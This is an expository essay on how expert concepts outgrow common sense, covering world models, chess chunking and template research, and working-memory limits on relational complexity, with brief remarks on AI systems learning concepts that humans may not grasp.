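# Expert knowledge, scientific revolutions and concepts beyond common sense

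## What it means for a concept to outgrow common sense

Specialists think with concepts that most people lack. A chess master takes in a position at a glance, a radiologist senses an abnormality in an X-ray before locating it, and a number theorist works with objects that other mathematicians would need months to learn about. Psychologists study these concepts as part of expertise, while historians and philosophers of science study them because scientific revolutions introduce ideas that are hard to state in the terms of older theories. More recently, AI researchers have begun studying them too, since machines also learn things that people find hard to follow. All of these researchers face the question of what keeps outsiders from grasping an expert's concept, whether lack of time, lack of words, the division of labour, or a limit on what a human mind can hold.

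### Concepts, common sense and world models

A concept is a reusable unit of thought that a mind uses to sort, predict and reason about things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), philosophers mostly accept that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts but disagree about what kind of thing they are. The philosopher Nicholas Shea uses the example of birds in *Concepts* (2024). Someone who classifies an animal as a bird can predict that it may fly off. When they learn that birds have feathers, they store that fact with the concept and can apply it to the next bird they see.

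A structural engineer's "factor of safety" works the same way. It is the load at which a structure would fail, divided by the heaviest load the engineer expects it to carry, so a footbridge that would fail at 60 tonnes and is expected to carry at most 20 has a factor of three. Anyone can repeat that definition and do the division, but it takes training to look at the drawings of a bridge and tell which loads to count, or whether a cable, a weld or the ground under a pier would fail first.

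Shea distinguishes two things that are often both called concepts. One is the mental representation, which refers to something in the world. The other, which Shea calls a conception, is the information a person uses to think about that thing. A patient who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles is wrong, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, but the patient's concept still refers to the same disease as the doctor's. By this standard, it is easy to share a concept with an expert. Someone who has only heard the words "quantum state" on the radio can refer to quantum states. The expert differs from this person in being able to use the concept to sort, predict and reason.

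In another respect, Shea's definition is strict, because it requires that a concept can figure in deliberate, conscious thought and combine freely with other concepts. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l", but they don't need a representation of either sound that they could think with to hear it, so Shea would not count the heard category as a concept. Some expert skills are similar. A specialist may sort images correctly and act on the result with little available to conscious thought except the verdict. The broader definition of a concept as a reusable unit for sorting, predicting and reasoning allows for such borderline cases, which matter a good deal in medicine and chess.

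Common sense is the set of everyday concepts of objects, causes, living things and minds that adults have without special training. Cognitive scientists describe much of it in terms of intuitive theories, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines as informal and usually incomplete understandings that arise without explicit instruction. Intuitive physics, for example, covers objects that move, collide and support each other, but not electromagnetism or quantum mechanics. Intuitive cosmology does not include dark energy, which is fundamental to the scientific account of the cosmos.

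Common sense works well within its range, though psychologists disagree about how well. Ullman (2026) points out in *Intuitive Physics* that untrained people quickly predict how things will fall, slide, ooze and crash. But they also make systematic mistakes. In an experiment from around 1980, researchers showed people a sketch of a ball moving through a spiral enclosure and asked them to draw its path after it came out. Many people, including physics students, drew a curve, although the ball would go straight. One interpretation is that people hold a pre-Newtonian theory of motion. But Ullman adds that such errors largely disappear when people watch a realistic moving scene, which suggests that some of them come from the sketch.

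People do not agree on everything they call common sense, as Penn Engineering's *The Commonalities of Common Sense* notes. Duncan Watts and Mark Whiting of the University of Pennsylvania used ratings from 2,046 participants to develop a way to measure how much of it individuals and groups share, according to CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, an account from their own laboratory. However, they studied agreement about claims, and two people can dispute a claim only if both understand it, so people can disagree a lot and still share concepts.

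A world model is a learned internal model that a mind or machine uses to predict what will happen. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) illustrates it with a photograph of a diver in mid-air. Anyone who looks at the picture expects the diver to splash into the water a second or two later, and knows that the dive would end in catastrophe if the pool were empty. The viewer supplies both outcomes, since neither is in the photograph.

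The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions. On Craik's account, a thinker translates outside events into symbols, reasons from these symbols to others, and translates the result back into events. An engineer can therefore find out whether a bridge will hold a train without building the bridge.

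Craik stressed that a model need not look like the thing it models. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a machine of pulleys and levers, but it combined oscillations in the same way as the sea does and so gave the right water level. Two models can therefore make the same predictions with quite different parts, so a machine that predicts as well as an expert might or might not share the expert's concepts.

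AI researchers now use "world model" for very different systems. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) writes that there is no consensus on what the term means. The team distinguishes models used mainly for understanding, which pick out the entities and mechanisms behind what a system observes, from models used mainly for prediction. It thinks understanding should come first. A model built for prediction can serve its purpose even if nobody can interpret its parts, as long as its forecasts are accurate. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) identifies a common element in the various uses of the term, a mapping from neural activity to some aspect of the real world. Its examples include place cells and grid cells, neurons that rats need to navigate. If a rat can have a world model in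 this sense, having one doesn't guarantee having concepts that a person would recognize.

### The puzzle of the expert and the layperson

A layperson and a specialist have the same kind of brain and learn by the same mechanisms. Researchers still dispute how much of common sense is innate and how much infants learn, but either way, the specialist started with the same abilities as everyone else. Yet years later, the specialist may explain something true and useful that the layperson cannot follow, even with goodwill on both sides.

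People usually share concepts easily. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the observation that human groups on different continents, with different languages and no common schooling, form similar concepts and can recognize each other's. Someone can teach the concept of an avocado without listing every avocado. A small hint is enough, because both people live in a world with the same fruit and the learner's own experience fills in the rest. Oddly, an expert's hint to a layperson often fails. Lack of experience may explain some of these failures, but it can hardly explain all of them, since some expert concepts concern things everyone has seen.

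Expert concepts grow out of common sense. Abstract equations can state the theory of electromagnetism completely, but Ullman observes that both its discovery and people's intuitive grasp of it depend on imagining everyday things such as colliding balls and sloshing liquids. An expert concept outgrows common sense when a person can no longer use it just by combining everyday concepts, however clearly someone explains the words.

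### Four reasons why a concept may be out of reach

Some concepts take years to learn. To understand the curvature of spacetime, a student needs calculus, then linear algebra, then the geometry of curved spaces, each building on the one before. Many students complete the sequence, but they cannot skip to the end, because the last concept is explained largely in terms of the earlier ones. Children have a similar experience on a smaller scale when they learn what division is. Shea cites evidence that they have to learn a small group of ideas together, the key one being that a quantity can be divided repeatedly without ever reaching zero.

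A concept may also be out of reach because the person who has it cannot put it into words. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes mentions the charismatic salesperson, who relies on thousands of learned rules of thumb that are hard to describe. Such a person can tell a serious customer from an idle one but will give a trainee a poor explanation of how. Philosophers and psychologists call this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people can use but cannot state. The trainee might learn it by working alongside the salesperson for a year, but longer lectures would not help much.

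Other knowledge is spread over many people. Nobody fully understands a modern airliner. One engineer knows the alloys in the turbine blades, another the airflow over the wing, and another the flight software. Each is an outsider to most of the subject and trusts the others' work. People also depend on what others know in everyday life, starting in early childhood, and they often believe they have learned something themselves when they are relying on someone else to know it, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes.

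Some concepts may also be impossible for any human to hold, however long they study and however good their teacher. Suppose a rule predicts which patients will respond to a drug by weighing a thousand measurements together, the effect of each measurement depends on all the others, and no shorter rule is nearly as accurate. A computer could apply the rule, and a person could work through the arithmetic on paper, but the person would never be able to think of the rule as a single idea. This example is invented, and whether any real concept is like it remains open. Been Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) write in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that much of the knowledge in large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, might be beyond the capacity of the individual talking to them.

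An incomprehensible result is weak evidence of a concept beyond human reach. According to *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025), human mathematics is full of concepts because human computation is weak, and people invent concepts to make the remaining search short enough for a human mind. A machine with far more computing power can search for longer and may need fewer concepts. A machine's argument that nobody can follow may therefore contain a concept beyond human reach, or it may be a very long calculation with no new concept in it.

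A concept can outgrow common sense for four reasons: it takes years to learn, it is hard to put into words, it is divided among many people, or it exceeds human capacity. The later sections give examples of these from chess, medicine, physics, mathematics and game programs. Many examples fit more than one reason. A radiologist's first impression of a scan, for instance, depends on years of learning and is also hard to describe.

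### Three tests of recognizability

Whether people can recognize a concept depends on which people, and on how much time and help they get. A concept passes the lay test if a layperson recognizes it at once, as with "bird". It passes the specialist test if someone trained in the field can learn it from examples and an explanation. It passes the unlimited-time test if at least one person could learn it with unlimited time and the best possible teaching. A concept that passes one test also passes those after it.

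A learner's feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether they have learned the concept, because people often fail to notice large gaps in their own understanding. A machine's fluent explanation may also be made up after the fact. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) therefore proposes a practical test: people taught by the AI should be able to solve problems, make predictions or design experiments that they could not before.

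The same work cites a 2018 experiment by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues that shows why the explanation matters. A computer program had learned a concept defined by a relation between things. Human participants could not reliably work out the concept from the training examples alone, but they could apply it to new cases when given the program's symbolic definition. A test that used only examples would have wrongly suggested that people could not understand the concept.

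The specialist test also depends on the teacher. Kim and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks they can't quite do alone but can do with guidance. They suggest that a language model could find such tasks for each person by tracking what the person already knows. This tailoring also makes the results hard to compare, since every learner has a different conversation. If one specialist fails to learn a concept, another with a different background, or the same one with a better teacher, may still succeed.

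The four reasons lead to different results on the three tests:

| Why the concept is out of reach | Lay test | Specialist test | Unlimited-time test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes years to learn | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Its owner cannot put it into words | Usually fails | Passes if practice can make up for the missing explanation | Passes, since one person already has it |
| It is spread over many people | Fails | Fails for the whole, passes for the parts | Unknown |
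| No human could hold it | Fails | Fails | Fails |

One entry is unknown because a person with unlimited time might learn every specialist's share of a subject and still be unable to combine them in one thought. The last column is also hard to fill in because nobody can run the unlimited-time test. One student who learns a concept proves that it passes, but however many students fail, another might still succeed. A claim that a concept is beyond every human being therefore has to rest on indirect evidence, such as measurements of how much a person can keep in mind at once.

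### Brain-like AGI and continual learning

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, and a brain-like AGI is one that would use learning principles similar to those of the human brain. Brains learn throughout life, with no separate training phase. A conventional language model acquires its lasting knowledge in training, and that knowledge stays fixed while people use the model. A brain-like AGI would keep adding to its world model for as long as it ran. In the concluding post of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes expects these additions to include concepts that people could understand only after years of study, or not at all. Such a system would begin with a human way of learning and could continue for the equivalent of many human lifetimes. Could people still recognize its concepts, and if so, by which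 of the three tests?

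## How chess experts come to see groups of pieces as single units

Chess is convenient for studying expert concepts because the rules are quick to learn, nothing on the board is hidden, and ratings measure each player's skill precisely. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot started the modern research in the 1940s by studying how players of different strengths choose a move. Chase and Simon (1973) report in *Perception in Chess* that he found no large difference in how many moves the players considered or how far ahead they looked. Masters may even have searched through fewer possibilities than weaker players. But they quickly thought of good moves to examine, while weaker players spent a lot of time working out the consequences of bad ones.

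De Groot found a clearer difference when he tested memory. He showed players an unfamiliar position from a master game for between 2 and 15 seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory on another board. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that de Groot's grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after at most five seconds, while his weakest player, a strong amateur, barely managed half. The best players also understood the position's main features in those few seconds and saw at least a reasonable move.

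### Three players and a two-second pause

William Chase and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to know what a master perceives in such a short time. They tested a master, a Class A player (an amateur two grades below master) and a beginner. In the memory task, each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it. If the first attempt was not perfect, the player got further five-second looks. Some positions came from the middle of real games and had about 25 pieces, and others came from endgames and had about half as many. Chase and Simon also made random positions by scattering the pieces from real positions over the board.

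After one look at a middle-game position, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the Class A player eight and the beginner four. In endgames the figures were about eight, seven and four. On the random boards the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master therefore did not have a better memory in general. He did not depend on remembering particular games either. In a second set of nine positions, he recalled 83% of the pieces in the four he recognized within a second and 79% in the other five.

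Chase and Simon explained the results in terms of chunks, which are familiar patterns that a person stores in long-term memory and handles as single units, much as a reader takes in a word without attending to each letter. Working memory, which holds the few items a person can keep active at once, may have room for only about five chunks. But if each chunk has four or five pieces, that is enough for 20 pieces or more.

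To find where one chunk ended and the next began, Chase and Simon used a second task, in which players copied a position that stayed in view. Videotapes showed when a player glanced back at the original. Players seldom took more than two seconds between pieces placed after a single glance, but they took about three seconds on average when they looked back in between. Chase and Simon assumed that players took in one chunk per glance, so they treated a two-second pause as a chunk boundary in the memory task as well.

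A pause could have other causes, such as hesitation, so they checked whether pieces placed without a pause between them belonged together. For each pair of pieces placed consecutively, they noted whether one attacked or defended the other, whether the two stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or type. Pairs placed in quick succession had several of these relations far more often than chance would produce, while pairs separated by a long pause looked much more like pairs picked at random. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were familiar patterns: pawn chains, castled kings and clusters of pieces of the same colour.

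The master recalled 7.7 chunks per middle-game position, compared with 5.7 for the Class A player and 5.3 for the beginner. This result does not fit the idea that all players have the same working memory capacity, which predicts that a master should recall larger chunks but not more of them.

### How a program learns a chunk

Simon and his colleagues wrote computer programs to show how chunking could work. The oldest, EPAM (Elementary Perceiver and Memorizer), dates from 1959 and is a general model of perception and memory. It sorts each pattern through a branching tree of tests to an endpoint, which stores a partial description of the pattern. In *Simulation of Expert Memory Using EPAM IV*, Richman, Staszewski and Simon (1995) describe two ways it learns. It can add a detail to a description it already has, which they estimate takes a person less than a second. It can also add a new test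 and branch to tell apart two patterns it used to confuse, which takes five seconds or more.

A castled king makes a good example. Castling is a move in which the king goes two squares towards a rook and the rook lands on the king's other side. Players name squares with a letter for the column and a number for the row, so after White castles on the short side, the king is on g1 and the rook on f1, behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2. A knight often stands on f3. A simplified version of the learning might go like this:

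1. The program already knows the row of three pawns. When it meets the castled position, its tests lead to the endpoint for those pawns.
2. It adds the king on g1 to the description there.
3. Later it meets the same pawns with the king in the corner, on h1. The tests lead to the same endpoint, but the description is now wrong.
4. The program adds a test for the king's square, with one branch for g1 and another for h1. It now has two chunks where it had one.
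5. Further positions add the knight on f3 to one of the chunks, or the rook on f1, or lead to new branches for the cases where they are missing.

In 1973 Simon and Kevin Gilmartin applied this method to de Groot's memory task in a program named MAPP. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, MAPP started from a conspicuous piece and ran the pieces around it through the tree. If it found a familiar chunk, it stored a label for it in working memory and moved to the next conspicuous piece, until it ran out of pieces or held seven labels. It then used the tree to turn each label back into pieces on squares.

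A later program, CHREST, learns its chunks from real games. *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) describes a simplified version that learned from several thousand grandmaster positions. In each position, it picked 20 squares at random, sorted the pieces within two squares of each, and added to its tree whenever it found a new pattern. One of its chunks was the castled king with the three pawns and the knight.

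In chunking theory, recognizing a chunk also brings possible moves to mind, because the player has learned rules of the form "if this pattern is on the board, consider that move". The player then imagines making one of these moves, sees new patterns in the imagined position, and gets further suggestions from those. This would explain de Groot's finding that masters choose better moves without searching more.

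### Where the figure of 50,000 comes from

Researchers have only estimated how many chunks a master's memory holds. When Simon and Gilmartin tested the program MAPP like a human player, it recalled more than a Class A player but less than a master. They then calculated that a program would need between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns to do as well as the best players. Later writers usually give the figure as 50,000, which Gobet, in *Chunks*, attributes to computer simulation and mathematical extrapolation. Simon and Chase compared it to the number of words a competent English speaker knows.

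Results from CHREST help explain why the range is so wide. Gobet and Simon let its tree grow to 70,000 nodes, the points in the tree that stand for patterns, and tested its recall along the way. The percentage of pieces it recalled followed the formula

recall = *a* + *b* × log(number of nodes),

where *a* and *b* are constants. Under this formula, going from 1,000 nodes to 10,000 improves recall by as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. This is what one would expect if a learner meets the common patterns early and the remaining ones are rare. It also means that a small change in the level of recall that counts as mastery makes a large difference to the number of chunks.

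The psychologist Dennis Holding thought that about 2,500 chunks might be enough, reasoning that players could use one chunk for an arrangement in either colour and anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon tested this with mirror images of positions. If White's castled king is on g1, reflecting the board from left to right puts it on b1, with the pawns on a2, b2 and c2. Every attack and defence stays the same, so a player whose chunks record only relations between pieces should recall the reflected position just as well.

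Players recalled fewer pieces when the left and right sides of the board were reversed. Masters' recall fell from 77% of the pieces to 63%. Weaker players also recalled less, and the average drop was about 10 percentage points. Recall by CHREST, which stores the exact square of every piece, dropped by about 11 points. Pertti Saariluoma found a stronger effect by swapping two quarters of a board. Players recalled the pieces in the swapped quarters less well than pieces on random boards.

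These experiments are good evidence that chunks include locations, but weaker evidence that they include colour. Gobet and Simon also reflected boards from top to bottom, swapping White's and Black's arrangements, and the players' performance did not reliably change. CHREST stores colours and lost only about two points on the same kind of board, so the human result is consistent with chunks that include colour and with chunks that don't. If one chunk can serve both colours, the true number of chunks might be as low as 25,000 instead of 50,000, which is still far more than 2,500.

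### Larger chunks and templates

*Five Seconds or Sixty?* acknowledges that parts of the original theory were wrong. In the 1973 version, a player who looks at a board for five seconds keeps the chunks only in working memory, so another task should push them out. Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position and gave some of them other work in the meantime. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8%, and even looking for the best move in a different position did no significant harm. In other experiments, masters looked at four or five boards in a row and could still rebuild much of each one.

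The original experiment also had weaknesses. It included only one master, who was out of practice, and players could hold only so many pieces in one hand. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, repeated it with 26 players, who placed pieces one by one on a screen with a mouse. The two-second boundary held up well once they subtracted the time for moving the mouse. Masters recalled larger chunks than Class A players did, but fewer than one additional chunk. This result fits better than the 1973 results with the idea that stronger and weaker players have equal working memory.

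The masters' largest chunk in a position averaged almost 17 pieces, compared with about five for the master in the 1973 study. The figure of 17 may be too high, because a master could place several chunks without a noticeable pause between them. In the 1996 experiment, which used the same kind of software, the average for normal positions was 11, still well above the 1973 figure.

To account for these findings, Gobet and Simon proposed that some chunks grow into templates. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots. The core might be a dozen pieces that usually stand on the same squares after a common opening, such as the Panov-Botvinnik Attack. The slots hold details that vary, such as where a particular knight stands. The template is also linked to typical plans and moves. Learning a template may take hours, but a player can fill its slots within seconds, and what goes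 into them enters long-term memory. A master who sees five boards in a row can therefore remember one template for each.

Templates probably do not fully explain masters' recall. Saariluoma built positions by combining quarters of the board from four different games, keeping each quarter in its usual place. No single template should fit such a position, but players recalled these positions about as well as real ones. Smaller chunks must therefore still account for much of the recall.

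Later research also corrected the best-known result of 1973, that masters have no advantage on random boards. Gobet cites a review of a dozen experiments in which masters recalled an average of 5.5 pieces from random boards after a short look, while the weakest players recalled 2.6. Most of these experiments were too small to detect the difference reliably. Chunking theory can explain the difference, because someone who knows many patterns is more likely to find one that occurs by chance. The table gives the percentage of pieces that players placed correctly after five seconds.

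| Experiment and type of position | Master | Expert | Class A | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase and Simon, real games | 62 | not tested | 34 | 18 |
| Chase and Simon, second set from real games | 81 | not tested | 49 | 33 |
| Gobet and Simon (1998), real games | 92 | 57 | 32 | not tested |
| Gobet and Simon (1998), random | 19 | 14 | 12 | not tested |

Chunks start to grow early in learning. Gobet and Jackson (2001), in *In Search of Templates*, trained two people who knew almost nothing about chess to memorize positions. Over fifteen sessions, their recall and the size of their chunks both increased along the kind of curve that template theory predicts. However, they practiced memorizing positions, and larger chunks don't help players win games until they know how to use them.

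### Is it really the patterns?

Holding had a more basic objection than the number of chunks. He thought that masters play better because they search more effectively, judge the resulting positions better and know more general principles. He pointed out that most chunks consist of pawns and that pawn formations suggest few moves. A player also cannot tell from patterns on the current board what will happen five moves later. He and Robert Reynolds ran an experiment in which they gave players random positions. Stronger players remembered these positions no better than weaker players, but they found better moves.

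Gobet and Simon reply that players can learn a lot from pawn formations, including where the other pieces belong, and that whole books deal with them. They also point out that Chase and Simon never limited recognition to the current board. A player who looks ahead from a random position may soon imagine positions with familiar patterns. That is a reasonable answer to the Reynolds experiment, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can easily check which patterns a player recognizes in an imagined position.

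Better evidence comes from a player whom Charness tested twice, nine years apart, as he improved from an ordinary club rating of about 1,600 to just over 2,400, which is master level. Gobet reports that at the second test the player searched about as deeply as before and examined no more positions, but he considered fewer first moves and his chunks were larger. Chunking theory predicts this result, although it comes from only one person. Players still need to search under the theory. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* suggests that templates can help them do so, for example by letting them think ahead from one type of position to another as well as move by move.

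Kim Vicente and JoAnne Wang raised a different objection in 1998. They argued that a theory of expert memory should begin with the material that experts remember. The rules of chess and the players' aims limit where pieces are likely to stand, and experts have learned these constraints. The experts' advantage should therefore grow with the number of constraints a position obeys, and vanish when it obeys none. Simon and Gobet replied that earlier work already contained this idea, and that the idea does not explain how a person remembers anything in five seconds.

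The usual random boards still obey some constraints, because they contain the pieces of a real game, only on the wrong squares. Gobet and a colleague later tested Vicente and Wang's theory with boards on which both the squares and the selection of pieces were random. Stronger players still remembered slightly more, which counts against the strict version of the theory. But this theory and the chunking theory mostly answer different questions, since constraints explain why patterns recur in chess and chunks explain how players use them.

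Some of what masters know may be strategic concepts rather than patterns of pieces. A "bad bishop", for example, is a bishop obstructed by several of its own pawns because they stand on the same colour squares as the bishop. Two boards can both have a bad bishop and look nothing alike. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power*, David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang argue that such strategic knowledge also helps experts remember positions. If they are right, counting familiar arrangements leaves out some of the most important concepts in chess.

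### What an outsider is missing

A single chess chunk is easy to explain. Anyone who knows how the pieces move can understand "king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, knight on f3" and set it up on a board. A master also knows what follows from it. For example, the three pawns protect the king but also block its escape, so if White's rook leaves the first row, a black rook that reaches that row may give checkmate. A beginner can learn this in a few minutes and probably learn the next such fact just as fast.

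Chess players have many chunks to learn, but storing them takes only a small part of the time needed for mastery. Gobet puts the time to learn a new chunk at about eight seconds. At that rate, 50,000 chunks would take only about 111 hours, whereas mastery takes years. A player must also meet the patterns often enough to remember them, build templates, and connect the chunks and templates to moves and plans. A complete list of a master's chunks would therefore be of little use to an outsider, even one who memorized it.

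Chess masters could not list the small groups of pieces they see. When they describe a position afterwards, they talk about the opening or the main plans and almost never mention these groups, so researchers have had to infer them from pauses of two seconds. Gobet and Simon report a suggestion by De Groot and Gobet that the groups are too obvious for masters to notice, and that masters may have no words for many of them.

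## Whether working memory limits the concepts people can grasp

Chess masters get around a small working memory by learning larger chunks. Some psychologists think a small working memory limits which concepts people can have. On this view, someone who cannot hold all the parts of an idea in mind at once cannot understand it, and more years of study may not help.

### Why some psychologists count seven items and others four

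George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) compared two kinds of task. In one, people heard a tone and had to say which of a set of tones it was. They could reliably tell only about six tones apart. In the other, people heard a list of items and had to repeat it in order. They could repeat about seven items.

Miller thought the similarity between these numbers was a coincidence. He measured information in bits, where one bit distinguishes between two equally likely alternatives. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so a list of seven digits carries about 23. If memory held a fixed amount of information, people should be able to repeat 23 binary digits (zeros and ones), but only two or three words from a list of a thousand, since each word carries about 10 bits. In fact they repeated about nine binary digits and about five words. Memory is limited mostly by the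 number of items, which Miller called chunks, whatever each one contains.

People can remember more by recoding, which is putting the same material into fewer, larger chunks. The number 149217761945 has twelve digits, too many for most people to repeat after one hearing. Someone who knows some history can split it into 1492, 1776 and 1945, the years of Columbus's first voyage, the American Declaration of Independence and the end of the Second World War. That person has to remember only three items and can turn each back into four digits. The same grouping helps much less if someone has never learned the dates.

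Miller also described an experiment by Sidney Smith with binary digits. The 18-digit sequence 101000100111001110 splits into 101, 000, 100, 111, 001 and 110. There are only eight possible groups of three, so each can have a name from 0 to 7, and the whole sequence becomes 504716. People who had studied a scheme of this kind for five or ten minutes remembered more binary digits than before, though fewer than Smith expected, probably because they were still translating one group when the next arrived. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Inyushin (2026), in *Representational recoding and capacity limits*, uses modern neuroscience to interpret this result as showing that learning put more information into each unit without adding units.

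Nelson Cowan of the University of Missouri argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that the true limit is three to five chunks on average. People can usually repeat a longer list of digits, but they may be silently rehearsing five digits while keeping three others in mind, or grouping digits together. Cowan therefore relied on tasks that make rehearsal and grouping difficult. For example, an experimenter can flash up many items too briefly for anyone to group them, or have people repeat a meaningless word aloud while they see a list. His figure of four is an estimate of what people can hold without those aids, which get them to roughly Miller's seven. Even four may be too high, since players in the chess experiment *Chunks in expert memory* usually rebuilt no more than three chunks.

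Recent work casts doubt on whether experimenters can prevent grouping. Chunharas and Brady (2026), in *Chunking, Attraction, Repulsion, and Ensemble Effects Are Ubiquitous in Visual Working Memory*, reanalyzed 137,986 trials from 11 datasets. In one experiment, 22 people saw up to six random colours for 150 milliseconds and then reported them on a colour wheel in any order. With three colours, the second answer fell in the half of the wheel centred on the first colour 62.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. The third answer fell there only 38.4% of the time. A choice to report similar colours one after the other could explain this pattern, but it cannot explain why people also reported the first colours as closer together than they really were. They seem to have remembered the colours partly as groups, even in an experiment that other researchers had used as evidence for separate items.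 Memory for colours is clearly still limited, since people's last answers were often close to guesses, but "four items" may be the wrong description of the limit.

### From a small memory to a limit on concepts

The argument that working memory limits concepts has three steps:

1. To understand a relation, a person must hold everything it relates in mind together.
2. People can relate only about four variables at once. A variable here is anything that can take different values, such as a price or a person's age.
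3. Some relations connect more variables than that, and nobody can break them into smaller relations without losing information.

If all three are true, there are relations that people cannot grasp. Halford, Wilson and Phillips develop this argument most fully in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*. They measure a relation's complexity by the number of variables it connects. If a person chooses a restaurant according to how much money they have, the relation has two variables, money and restaurant. If they also spend more on important occasions, but mainly when they have plenty of money, it has three. Hunger could be a fourth if it makes them spend freely except when they are very poor.

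Relating things is different from storing them. Someone adding 79 and 86 in their head may store a partial result for later, but they have to use the 9 and the 6 together to get 15. In an experiment reported in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019), people remembered lists of words and then had to produce a particular one. They made more mistakes on longer lists, but they mostly gave another word from the same list and very rarely one from outside it. This suggests that remembering where each word belonged was harder than remembering the words themselves. Relations depend on knowing where each item belongs, because "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words.

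Halford and colleagues also explain when a relation can be broken up. Suppose John played tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. These facts involve a person, a game and a place, but each game is played in only one place, so they can be split into two smaller relations, who plays which game and where each game is played. Now suppose Mark also played soccer at the school. Someone who knows only the two smaller relations knows that John plays soccer and that soccer is played at the school, and might wrongly conclude that John played soccer there. Splitting the facts by person or by place leads to similar mistakes. To avoid them, a person now has to relate all three things together.

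### An experiment with up to five variables

Graeme Halford and three colleagues tested the limit directly in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They recruited 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. Each participant saw a bar graph of invented data on an everyday topic and filled in the missing parts of a description to match it.

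In one problem, people preferred fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference was stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, which is a two-way interaction. If that difference also depended on whether the cakes were iced, it would be a three-way interaction. Every variable had two values, so each extra variable doubled the number of bars. To make sure that people were not just struggling with more material, the researchers compared one three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions that had the same total number of bars and about as much text.

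Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and with five-way interactions they did no better than chance. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes a typical remark about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". Halford and his colleagues concluded that a structure with four variables is at the limit of human capacity.

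The result is good evidence that people find it very hard to relate many variables at once in an unfamiliar problem. The exact number is less certain, partly because the researchers did not always count variables in the same way. In an earlier survey, Halford and colleagues asked 30 experienced people for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way. The researchers took the most common answer as evidence for a limit of four, counting the three variables that interact plus the outcome they affect. By that count, a four-way interaction has five variables, but in 2005 the researchers counted it as four.

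Children may show what it is like to be below such a limit. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two things, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. If Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carla, a person has to relate all three to work out that Ann is taller than Carla. On this theory, most two-year-olds could not do it however well someone explained it. But older children also know more, so we can't conclude from age alone that capacity makes the difference.

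### Chunking and working in stages

People use concepts that involve more than four variables. Halford and colleagues explain this partly by chunking. Velocity relates a distance to a time, but a driver can treat it as a single quantity, the position of a needle on a dial. A physics student can then use velocity to define acceleration, treat acceleration as one quantity too, and multiply it by mass to get force. The student never has to relate more than four things at once.

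The drawback of chunking, they say, is that a person cannot reach the relations inside a chunk while using it as a unit. Suppose a driver brakes steadily and stops in half the usual distance. A student who thinks of acceleration as just a number has to go back to speed and distance to find that the force on the car doubles.

This drawback is often minor, because people can open a chunk and close it again. It also helps that distance and time affect the force only through the acceleration, so nothing else in the problem depends on what is inside that chunk. Chunking works less well when a variable inside one chunk changes the effect of a variable inside another. The person then has to keep opening both and may never see the whole relation at once.

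People can also work out an interaction in stages. Suppose fresh carrot cake is rated 50 points above frozen, and fresh chocolate cake 20 points above frozen. The difference of 30 points is the two-way interaction. If the same calculation for iced cakes gives 10, subtracting 10 from 30 gives a three-way interaction of 20. A bar graph of a five-way interaction has 32 bars, and calculating the interaction takes 31 subtractions of one number from another, which anyone could do with a pencil. A defender of the capacity argument could reply that this person has calculated the interaction without understanding it, since they still can't explain what it means in terms of all five variables.

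That reply is reasonable in this case, but it does not hold for every relation among five variables. Suppose a hall lamp has five switches, and flipping any one of them changes whether the lamp is on. The effect of each switch depends on the positions of all the others, and nobody can tell whether the lamp is on from the positions of only four. This five-way interaction is still easy to understand. If the lamp is off when all the switches are down, it is on whenever an odd number are up. A person who has the concept of an odd number does not need to think about five switches separately.

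Halford and colleagues allow for this, because they count only the variables that remain after a person has simplified the relation in every available way. But the argument then supports only the weaker conclusion that people cannot grasp a relation among many variables if they have no concept or procedure that simplifies it, and somebody may find one later. Halford and colleagues also point out that a person who cannot represent the structure of a task cannot work out a strategy for it without being taught. A small working memory may therefore limit what people discover by themselves more than what they can learn from others.

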